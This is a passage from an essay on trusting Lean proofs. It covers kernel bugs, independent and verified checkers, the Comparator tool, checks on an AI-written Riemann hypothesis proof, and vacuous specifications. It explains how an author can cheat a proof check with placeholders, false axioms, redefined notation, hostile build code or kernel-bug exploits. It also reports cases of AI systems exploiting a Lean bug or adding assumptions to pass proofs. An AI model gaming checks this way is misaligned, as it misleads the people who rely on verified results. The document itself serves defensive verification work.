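Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case on 30 July in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He questioned a central part of Lean's defence, which is that Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can recheck. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had also missed the error in this case. He also argued that systems that store proofs tend to have large kernels,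 which are more likely to contain faults.

His preferred design dates from the 1970s, when Robin Milner created the programming language ML for proof assistants. In such a system, "theorem" is a protected type, and only the few functions in the kernel can create a value of that type. Other code can call those functions in any order but can't make a theorem without them, so the system doesn't need to keep a record of the proof.

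De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same case, because the false proof had to exploit two different bugs in two programs and would have failed against a current version of nanoda.

De Moura has also cited a 2022 case as a successful catch, but it is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Carneiro writes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, and that the old independent checkers didn't work with Lean 4. In the discussion that began with Limperg (2023), *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, de Moura himself listed a Lean 4 version of nanoda as a long-term plan. Someone could have caught a fault in 2022 with an unfinished checker, but the case is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

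The faults of July and August 2026 are a better test:

| Fault | Fix released | Did nanoda reject the false proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types (Collatz) | 28 July | Only the current version did |
| Other mistakes from Selsam's first search | 10 August | Yes |
| Inconsistent answers about equality | 21 August | Yes |
| Data extracted from proofs | 21 August | No |
| Overflow of the reference counter | 21 August | Not affected |

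Nanoda would therefore have stopped most of these attacks. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute Paulson, because people and AI systems had already found the faults before they tried the false proofs on nanoda. But someone deciding whether to accept a proof mainly needs false proofs to be rejected, and an extra checker clearly helps with that.

Nanoda has also had faults. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes one in how it checked the rules for recursion on whole numbers. A checker should work out these rules and compare them with the rules in the file. Nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so any rules passed, including ones that led to a proof of False. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December 2026 it had 36 checkers, according to Breitner.

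The number of checkers matters less than how different they are. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug because he adapted its handling of inductive types from the official kernel. But Lean's developers believe lean4lean lacks the fault that let both the official kernel and nanoda extract data from proofs. If they are right, no false proof in the table would have passed all three checkers, using the current versions of nanoda and lean4lean.

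There is good evidence for Paulson's complaint about large kernels. In Lean 3, software outside the kernel translated nested types into simpler ones. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that part. But Lean 3 also stored its proofs as objects that other programs could check, so a system can store proofs without having a large kernel. Lean 3 has a clean record, but people might have found bugs in it if they had been able to search it with the AI models of 2026.

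Paulson would rather build complicated features from a few basic principles than add them to the kernel as new rules. He wasn't sure why Lean's kind of logic doesn't do the same for recursion. Breitner has since written a tool that constructs any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones, along with proofs that the result obeys the expected rules. This suggests that much of what Lean's kernel assumes could be derived instead. Derived rules have a practical drawback, though, because a proof has to invoke them explicitly, while Lean's kernel applies its built-in rules automatically.

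Storing proofs also lets users check them in a separate program that never runs the author's code, an advantage that Paulson's argument leaves out. Milner's design works only if the programming language prevents other code from interfering with the kernel, and Lean's language doesn't. Limperg showed that code in a Lean file could add False to the list of proved theorems without sending anything to the kernel, and the list of axioms showed no sign of it. In the same discussion, Carneiro called it extremely risky to run a small trusted program in the same memory as a large untrusted one. He thought that some versions of ML might be safe enough, but usually not the ones people use.

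Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. His first choice is Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. Lean's developers have also turned to verified kernels.

### Kernels with their own proofs

Carneiro's lean4lean was the first attempt to verify a checker for Lean 4. He wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about the program. It is practical to use, taking 59 minutes to check Mathlib and its dependencies, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel.

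The work exposed a soundness bug in the official kernel long before the proof was complete. Each expression in Lean stores a number that shows whether it contains variables still waiting for a value. Extremely deep nesting made this number too large for its fixed storage space. Lean then printed an error message but carried on with the value 0, which means "no variables". The kernel could therefore treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant, and conclude that two different expressions were equal. Carneiro discovered the bug because he couldn't prove that the relevant function was correct, and he then worked backwards from the failed proof to a real contradiction.

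Carneiro's paper reports proofs for the main functions that check expressions against a fixed list of definitions. The proofs don't cover inductive types or the step that adds new definitions to the list. The Collatz bug was in this unverified part, and de Moura expects that Carneiro would have found it when trying to complete the proof.

Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July he asked Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. The checker was too slow for everyday use, but it led to con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a complete consistency proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) announced con-leche in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, and in November people used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

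Con-leche's theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a *model* in set theory. A model represents each type as a set and each member of the type as an element of that set. The members of a proposition are its proofs, so each proof becomes an element of the proposition's set. The model represents False as the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have an element, which is impossible.

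The proof assumes that the set theory is free of contradictions. Con-leche follows Carneiro's earlier model, which uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with *inaccessible cardinals*. The model needs these because Lean arranges types in an endless series of levels. New types formed from those in a level, such as the type of all functions from one to another, stay in that level. The set that represents a level has to be large enough to contain them all, and an inaccessible cardinal is the size of such a set. ZFC can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, but mathematicians have worked with them for decades without finding a contradiction.

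Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency without outside assumptions. This assumption also closely matches what Lean can prove. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean's logic and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can establish exactly the same statements in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is one of the statements in this language, so a genuine Lean disproof would be exactly as trustworthy as a disproof in that set theory.

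Con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in its checking algorithm, including the kind behind the Collatz case. The proof doesn't slow the program, which executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

The argument is partly circular because the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, and an unknown bug in that kernel could have let a mistaken proof through. This would matter only if the proof contained a mistake that happened to trigger the bug and con-leche also had a fault of its own. Checking the proof with nanoda can reduce the risk further.

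The more practical concern is that the theorem is about con-leche's source code, so Lean's compiler, runtime and large-number library must still be trusted. The reference-counter overflow in the runtime could have corrupted a verified kernel's memory and led it to a wrong answer, even though its algorithm was correct.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, has been proved to follow con-leche's checking algorithm using Aeneas, the tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. A false proof that exploits a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would probably fail in con-ron, because Rust has a different compiler and runtime. Lean now includes both kernels as well as nanoda and lean4lean. A single command can run them all, along with a version of the official kernel that is designed to stop when it detects memory corruption.

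Con-leche and con-ron aren't fully independent, because they use the same algorithm and rely on the same consistency theorem. A mistake in the statement of that theorem would affect both. Con-ron also depends on Aeneas to represent the Rust code accurately. Neither proof covers the hardware, so a memory error could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. Repeating the check on another machine would very likely reveal an accidental error of this kind, but a design fault in the processor could affect every machine of the same type.

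Lean4lean may soon provide another verified kernel. In October, de Moura expected Carneiro to finish verifying it within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the proofs about Lean's underlying logic, but nobody had published those proofs.

These extra checks are becoming harder to run as AI-written proofs grow. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, several times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers doesn't scale to projects of this size. His team is working on a more compact file format and on external checkers that recheck only what has changed.

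## How should a proof from an untrusted author be checked?

Even a kernel with no bugs checks only the definitions and proofs that reach it. A Lean project from a stranger or a language model can build without errors even if its author left a step unproved, added a false assumption, or changed what the symbols in the theorem mean. The Lean Language Reference recommends always using a tool called Comparator for unreviewed proofs like these. An earlier edition of the same page described this as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes.

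### What a successful build can hide

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that can replace any missing proof:

```lean
theorem limitDose_safe (request cap : Int) (h : 0 ≤ cap) :
    0 ≤ limitDose request cap ∧ limitDose request cap ≤ cap := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this with a warning, so that people can sketch a long proof and fill in the steps later. But if a theorem in another file uses `limitDose_safe`, the editor still gives that theorem the blue double tick that means "proved". One warning is easy to overlook in a project with thousands of files.

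An author can also declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. For example, an axiom that the request never exceeds the cap could look like an assumption about how nurses use the pump. But if the author states it for all whole numbers, it implies 1 ≤ 0, and the author can then prove any statement.

Lean keeps track of both. It converts each placeholder into an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those in other files. An ordinary proof needs at most three:

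- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: equivalent objects become equal when we group them into classes.
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick a member of any type that has one.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the last section would fail this test.

The axiom list doesn't reveal changed notation. Lean lets authors redefine symbols, so an author could make `a ≤ b` true for all numbers. The text of `limitDose_safe` would look the same, but the theorem would be trivial to prove for any function, without extra axioms. Rute (2025) describes a similar trick with redefined addition that passes the build, the axiom check and `lean4checker`, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again.

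Building a Lean project runs the author's code. Lean's proof commands are programs, and they can do anything the user's account can do. They could delete files, or add a theorem to the list of proved results without sending it to the kernel. `lean4checker` catches simple forms of the second trick. But code that has taken over the computer could also tamper with the checking tools, so no check run on that computer afterward can be trusted.

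### How Comparator works

Lean's *Comparator* was built to judge proofs by language models in a series of mathematics competitions. The user first writes a *challenge*, a file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. For the pump, it would contain the definition of `limitDose` and the theorem above. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may use. The challenge may import only trusted libraries. The user must not have compiled the author's files on the same computer beforehand, because compiling them could alter the challenge.

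Comparator builds the challenge before it runs any of the author's code. It then builds the author's *solution* in a sandbox, where code can read files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder. Hostile code can still run there, but it shouldn't be able to change the challenge or the checking programs. The sandbox has a known vulnerability, and Comparator's instructions include a further restriction to guard against it.

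The next step is to export the proof. Lean loads its compiled files straight into memory, so a deliberately malformed file could corrupt the program that reads it. Comparator avoids loading them by having a separate program, also in the sandbox, convert each one into a list of definitions, statements and proofs, with no code to run. Because no hostile code runs alongside the kernel, the bug that Hulin found in July 2026 didn't affect Comparator, as the Lean Language Reference confirms.

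Comparator then checks that the solution's statement, and every definition it depends on, match those in the challenge. The exported data records which function each symbol refers to, so a redefined ≤ shows up as a different function. Comparator would also reject a solution that changed `limitDose` to always return 0, because the definition would no longer match.

If the statements match, Comparator checks that the proof uses only axioms on the user's list and sends the whole proof through Lean's kernel. It can also run nanoda, and the user then needs only one of the two checkers to be correct. Nanoda has to be up to date, as the Collatz disproof showed.

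Each step catches a different problem:

| Problem | First check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Placeholder in the theorem's own proof | Build warning |
| Placeholder in an imported file | List of axioms |
| False axiom | List of axioms |
| Theorem stored without a kernel check | Second pass through the kernel |
| Changed notation or definition | Comparison with the challenge |
| Code that attacks the computer during the build | Sandbox |
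| Malformed compiled file | Export |
| Proof that exploits a kernel bug | A checker without that bug |

The comparison is weaker when the challenge leaves a definition for the author to fill in. Suppose we want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so we ask for a statement A, meant to be either "true" or "false", and a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to A. The author can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this because it can check only the name and type of a definition that the challenge leaves open. Lean therefore requires a further check of such answers, by a person if necessary.

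This matters for AI-written software because a model that writes both the program and the proof is filling in a definition. If the challenge left the definition of `limitDose` to the model, a version that always returned 0 would pass.

Lean also has a simpler command, `lake check`, which de Moura introduced in October 2026. It exports a whole project in a sandbox and rechecks it with the official kernel. Adding `--paranoid` also runs the other kernels that come with Lean. Users can turn off the sandbox with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

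`lake check` can confirm that a project's proofs are valid, but the user still has to find out what they prove and which axioms each one uses. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from a website written by AI models, describes running the command on a project whose only theorem used no axioms. The command still listed all three standard axioms, because its list also covers Lean's core library. To find the axioms behind one theorem, the user needs `#print axioms` or Comparator.

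### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Some readers might assume that the Lean code guarantees those papers are correct. Others might dismiss it, because Lean's kernel has had bugs and AI systems may exploit them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, rejects both views in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He argues that we first need to answer four questions about the code:

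1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A person who knows both Lean and the mathematics usually has to answer the first question. Comparator can answer the third if somebody has written a correct challenge, and running several checkers gives good evidence on the fourth.

The second question matters because, as Rute notes, AI-written proofs often don't compile. Compiling a large project also requires a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox on his own machine, which soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and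 the proof compiled on it.

Code that compiles today may also fail under a later version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland found that two of its 26 Lean files no longer compiled under version 4.36.0, so anyone who publishes a proof should say which version it needs.

When Buzzard wrote in mid-November, nobody had systematically asked these questions about the OpenAI papers. He had no reason to expect the code to fail, but someone still had to do the checks.

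### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could read the argument in a day, or probably in a year, so confidence in it had to come from the checks.

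The first of Buzzard's questions was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained the statement:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In ordinary mathematics the function is undefined at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so the definition excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

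Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the proof on the day of its release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results as of 22:05 UTC:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Send every compiled file through Lean's kernel | Accepted | Finished at about 18:17 |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
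| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparison with the challenge | Statements match | Finished at 21:19 |
| lean4lean, on the compiled files | Accepted | Finished at about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | – |

Lean's kernel appears twice because the two runs guard against different problems. The first run read the compiled files, which hostile code could have tampered with, and the second read the exported data. The second was slower because it could use only one thread.

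Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. This ruled out the simple cheat of supplying an altered Mathlib in which "Riemann hypothesis" meant something easier. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. One of the five was a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation and passed only after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because it used a kind of type they didn't support, but they did not reject it. A newer version of con-leche handled the type. When a proof uses unusual features, fewer checkers may be able to check it.

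The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's four questions in turn and certified the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the project and obtained the same exported data. Comparator and con-leche had matched the theorem against a challenge that imported only Mathlib. Lean's official kernel had now accepted the exported proof, as had con-leche, con-ron and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages.

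Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the files Alpöge had published. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the project compiled, used only the standard axioms, and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. He also scanned the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, and Claude had also helped to find the proof. If these had been the only checks, a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether Claude had reported the results accurately. This is much less of a concern because many people have repeated the work and the files are public. Sutherland estimates that running Comparator on the exported proof takes about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, which is a lot for a laptop, but many universities and companies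 have machines that can run it.

The checks showed that the theorem is true but not why. A working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

On 25 November a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. A short proof needs the same checks as a long one, but repeating them takes far less work, and people are more likely to understand the argument.

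### Do AI systems cheat on proofs?

Nobody has suggested that the Riemann proof exploited a bug, and the checks would have made that very difficult. But many AI-written proofs are checked only by an ordinary build. How much we can trust those proofs depends partly on whether AI systems cheat without being asked to.

Kudryashov and Rute (2025) discussed a Lean bug that a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have found. Lean printed no warning about a placeholder, but it also never added the theorem to its list of proved results. `lean4checker` rechecks only what is on that list, so it reported no errors. Kudryashov thought an ordinary build would have exposed the problem, but Rute replied that the faulty proof passed the build too. Comparator should catch this kind of fault, because it looks for the theorem by name in the exported data and wouldn't find it.

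The model could benefit from the bug without understanding it. A few days after the DeepSeek discussion, Rute warned that AI systems could learn to exploit such weaknesses through reinforcement learning, in which rewarding successful attempts makes similar ones more likely.

Breitner's experience, mentioned in the last section, is more reassuring. He has come across apparent examples of agents exploiting Lean bugs unasked, but he calls them publicity stunts in which somebody made the agent look sneaky. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the DeepSeek case, because a model can stumble on a bug over many training attempts without looking for one.

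An author can also cheat without exploiting a bug, and that is usually easier. Earlier sections described a coding agent that added an assumption to get rid of failing proof obligations, and solutions to the AlgoVeri benchmark that assumed a contradiction. Some of the AlgoVeri solutions that failed the benchmark's extra check had simply used an easier algorithm, and another language model did the judging, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often models cheat. The audits of AI-written cryptographic libraries found no added assumptions of this kind.

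There is good evidence that AI systems sometimes take shortcuts around a proof, but little evidence that they attack the proof checker unprompted. The scarcity of known attacks is hard to interpret, because people who only run a build are unlikely to notice a successful one. It would be more convincing if a large set of proofs had all been checked with Comparator and several current checkers and few attacks had been found.

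Developers can remove many of the incentives to cheat by using the same checks during training, so that a model gets no reward for a placeholder, an extra axiom or a changed statement. The model could still earn a reward by exploiting a kernel bug or escaping the sandbox, and the bug hunts of 2026 showed that AI systems can find kernel bugs when asked. Developers therefore need to keep their checkers up to date and recheck the proofs they have already rewarded whenever somebody reports a new bug.

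## Does the specification say what was meant?

The checks in the last section can establish that a proof is valid and proves the statement in the challenge file, but not that the statement is worth proving. For example, the dose limiter's contract requires only a dose between 0 and the cap, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. A specification is *vacuous* if it is so weak that wrong programs also satisfy it.

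We can strengthen the contract by asking what it still allows. First we could add that a request already in range must pass through unchanged, which rules out the function that always returns 0. But if the cap is 500, the pump could still answer a request for 501 with any dose from 0 to 500. Two more postconditions close that gap:

```dafny
ensures 0 <= request <= cap ==> dose == request
ensures request > cap ==> dose == cap
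ensures request < 0 ==> dose == 0
```

The contract now allows only one dose for each request and cap, but that may still not be the dose the hospital wants. If a nurse types 5000 instead of 50, the contract requires the pump to give the largest permitted dose, when it would probably be safer to refuse the request and sound an alarm.

Sorting takes more steps. Suppose the input is the list 2, 1, 2, so the correct output is 1, 2, 2. Each row of this table adds a requirement to the rows above it:

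| Requirement added | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list |
| It has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It contains every value from the input | 1, 1, 2 |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

Specifications can also be too strict. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number isn't there. They give four faulty specifications:

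- The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, so the theorem doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers.
- The precondition checks only the list's length and therefore admits unsorted lists.
- The postcondition doesn't allow −1.
- The postcondition accepts any position where the number occurs, even if it isn't the first.

The second and third faults can make a correct program impossible to verify, so somebody will probably notice them. The first and fourth weaken the theorem and make it easier to prove, and the verifier's output does not reveal them.

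If nothing can satisfy a statement's assumption, the statement is trivial to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematical reasoning into formal language. The input was a deliberately wrong step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The translator Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the wrong step becomes provable.

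### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

How often AI systems write specifications this weak depends on what we measure. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three properties that developers often report as a single "verified" rate:

- *Acceptance*: the verifier reports no errors.
- *Binding*: at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification file.
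- *Fidelity*: the specification captures what the user asked for.

They first reran a method that Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula published in 2025. A language model, in this case Claude Opus 4.7, solves a programming problem in Dafny, and a compiler translates the verified program into Python. The last two columns are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted:

| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Binding postcondition |
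|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | About 11% | 2.3% |

Almost 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny proved only what it checks in every program, for example that loops end and that the code never reads beyond the end of a list, so a program that always returned the wrong answer could pass.

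Most of the programs were right, but the evidence for this is HumanEval's standard tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than the proofs. Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report the results, not the method itself. The example in the original prompt has no postcondition, only a list of expected results that Dafny assumes during verification and the program checks when it runs. The model may have copied this pattern, but the experiment can't separate the prompt's effect from other causes.

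The 1.9% figure is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues warn, a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. The exact contract for the dose limiter would fail their binding check because its postconditions are written out in full instead of mentioning a separate predicate, but a postcondition that mentions a predicate defined as "true" would pass. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second because it tests only which names appear. The 5.3% figure is more informative, because a program without a postcondition has no stated requirement on its result.

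Their second experiment used their own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the binding check. It produced Rust programs in which every component had a Dafny proof. On the MBPP-Rust benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On problems from another benchmark, VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed.

These failures could have come from a wrong specification, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or a mistake in the tests, and the study didn't determine how often each happened. A weak specification also doesn't always lead to a failure, because the model may still write a correct program. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 also passed checks that the precondition matched a reference and the postcondition rejected wrong outputs.

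Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined the meaning of the contracts more directly. They had AI systems write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust functions, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results they could evaluate. They then checked each contract in three ways. They tried to prove that the precondition was never true or that the postcondition was always true, they ran test cases, and they tried to prove that the contract was equivalent to a reference contract.

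Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three checks. The first check caught 104 completely empty contracts, or 1.5%, and the test cases caught 23.6%. Contracts that permit some wrong results are therefore a much bigger problem than contracts that permit everything. For example, one contract for a function that should return a shortest list from a collection fixed the length of the result but didn't require the result to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9].

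The 42.3% figure probably understates the share of good contracts. Over half of the contracts that failed at least one check did so only because Verus couldn't prove part of the equivalence, which doesn't show that the contracts differ. The comparison also covered inputs outside the preconditions, where a difference may not matter.

Wang and colleagues also show that acceptance rate is a bad way to compare AI systems, because a system can raise it by writing contracts that guarantee less. With GPT-4o as the model, a workflow called AutoVerus got 77.0% of its contracts accepted, compared with 73.4% for a rival, StarVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were provably always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

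### When the reference is wrong

Comparing a contract with a reference works only if the reference is right. The CLEVER benchmark contains 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of those references arguably wrong.

They gave the problems to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent read the English description and wrote its own specification without seeing the reference. A new instance of the agent then tried to prove the two were equivalent. If it failed, it had to explain whether the reference was wrong, the new specification was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the English.

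Sosso and colleagues call a specification *valid* if it passed this process as a reasonable reading, and *accepted* if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference, which is CLEVER's own criterion. Over three rounds with different prompts, Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%), but an accepted one for only 67 (41.6%).

Most of the gap comes from errors in the reference specifications. One describes a cipher but shifts the letters the wrong way, so it specifies decryption instead of encryption. Another requires the smallest prime in a list, while the English description requires the largest. A third is so weak that a program that always answers "YES" satisfies it.

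Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain mistakes in how the author used Lean. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if … then". In the dose limiter, this would replace the precondition with a requirement that "the cap is at least 0 and the dose is in range". No dose can satisfy this when the cap is −5, so no program meets the specification. In 12 other references, missing brackets changed how Lean grouped the conditions.

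Another 13 problems had a sound reference, but the English allowed more than one reading. For example, one problem is to find the root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root, but every agent required an exact one. Neither the description nor the examples mention approximation. Claude also wrote up to four specifications per problem to cover different readings, but this added only a few matches.

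CLEVER's criterion can also accept worthless specifications. Its equivalence theorem has this form:

> for every program f: (f meets the first specification on every input) if and only if (f meets the second specification on every input)

If no program can meet either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every program f, so the theorem is true. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Requiring the specifications to be equivalent on each input separately would prevent this, as would requiring an example of a program that meets each specification.

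The 98.8% figure is less well supported than the finding that 80 references were faulty. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every fault reported in their benchmark, and the agents based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi had identified nearly all the same references as faulty. But Claude itself judged the new specifications valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For 34 others, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification.

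### Lean statements and the papers they accompany

The same mismatch can occur between a mathematics paper and its Lean code. Buzzard reports on the Xena Project blog that 290 of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but is not the full conjecture. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that Lean had checked more than it had.

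Buzzard also gives an example of how Fermat's Last Theorem can be misstated in Lean. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and if someone forgets to exclude it, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too weak is more dangerous because Lean still accepts the proof.

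The statement can take a lot of work to read if it relies on new definitions. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in mid-November Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

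He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense for some errors. The theorem gives a complete list of the groups, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to cover extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

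Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, make two arguments against relying on Lean to check AI-written mathematics. The first is that a Lean proof doesn't certify the written proof it accompanies. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorisation in its translation, and Lean accepted the result.

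This kind of repair seems to be common. Of the specialised translators tested in *FaithformBench*, those better at translating correct reasoning were also more likely to correct errors silently.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound its result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct.

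This matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas. It matters much less for software, where users need the theorem to be the right one but rarely care whether its proof follows an explanation in English.

The second argument concerns the theorem itself. Imagine a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials. For a chosen polynomial, it defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that

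> (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. Suppose the polynomial is x + y − n. Whatever n is, x = n and y = 0 is a solution, so no n has the required property. But Lean's standard function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, confirms that 4 = 4, and compiles the translation even though the textbook's r doesn't exist.

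To translate such remarks faithfully, an AI system would have to determine whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every polynomial on the list if the polynomials can have at least nine unknowns besides n, even if the program can consult an oracle that correctly reports whether any other program will eventually stop. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude, informally, that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

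The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on a person reading one statement. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every one of infinitely many definitions. For any one definition, n either exists or doesn't, and finding out may be easy. For x + y − n, it took one line. Some definitions depend on unsolved problems, but then the textbook's author doesn't know whether the remark makes sense either.

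A translator can also avoid the question by adding an assumption that n exists. The Lean theorem is then weaker than the textbook's remark, but anyone who reads it can see why. Or the translator can leave the remark untranslated until somebody proves that n exists.

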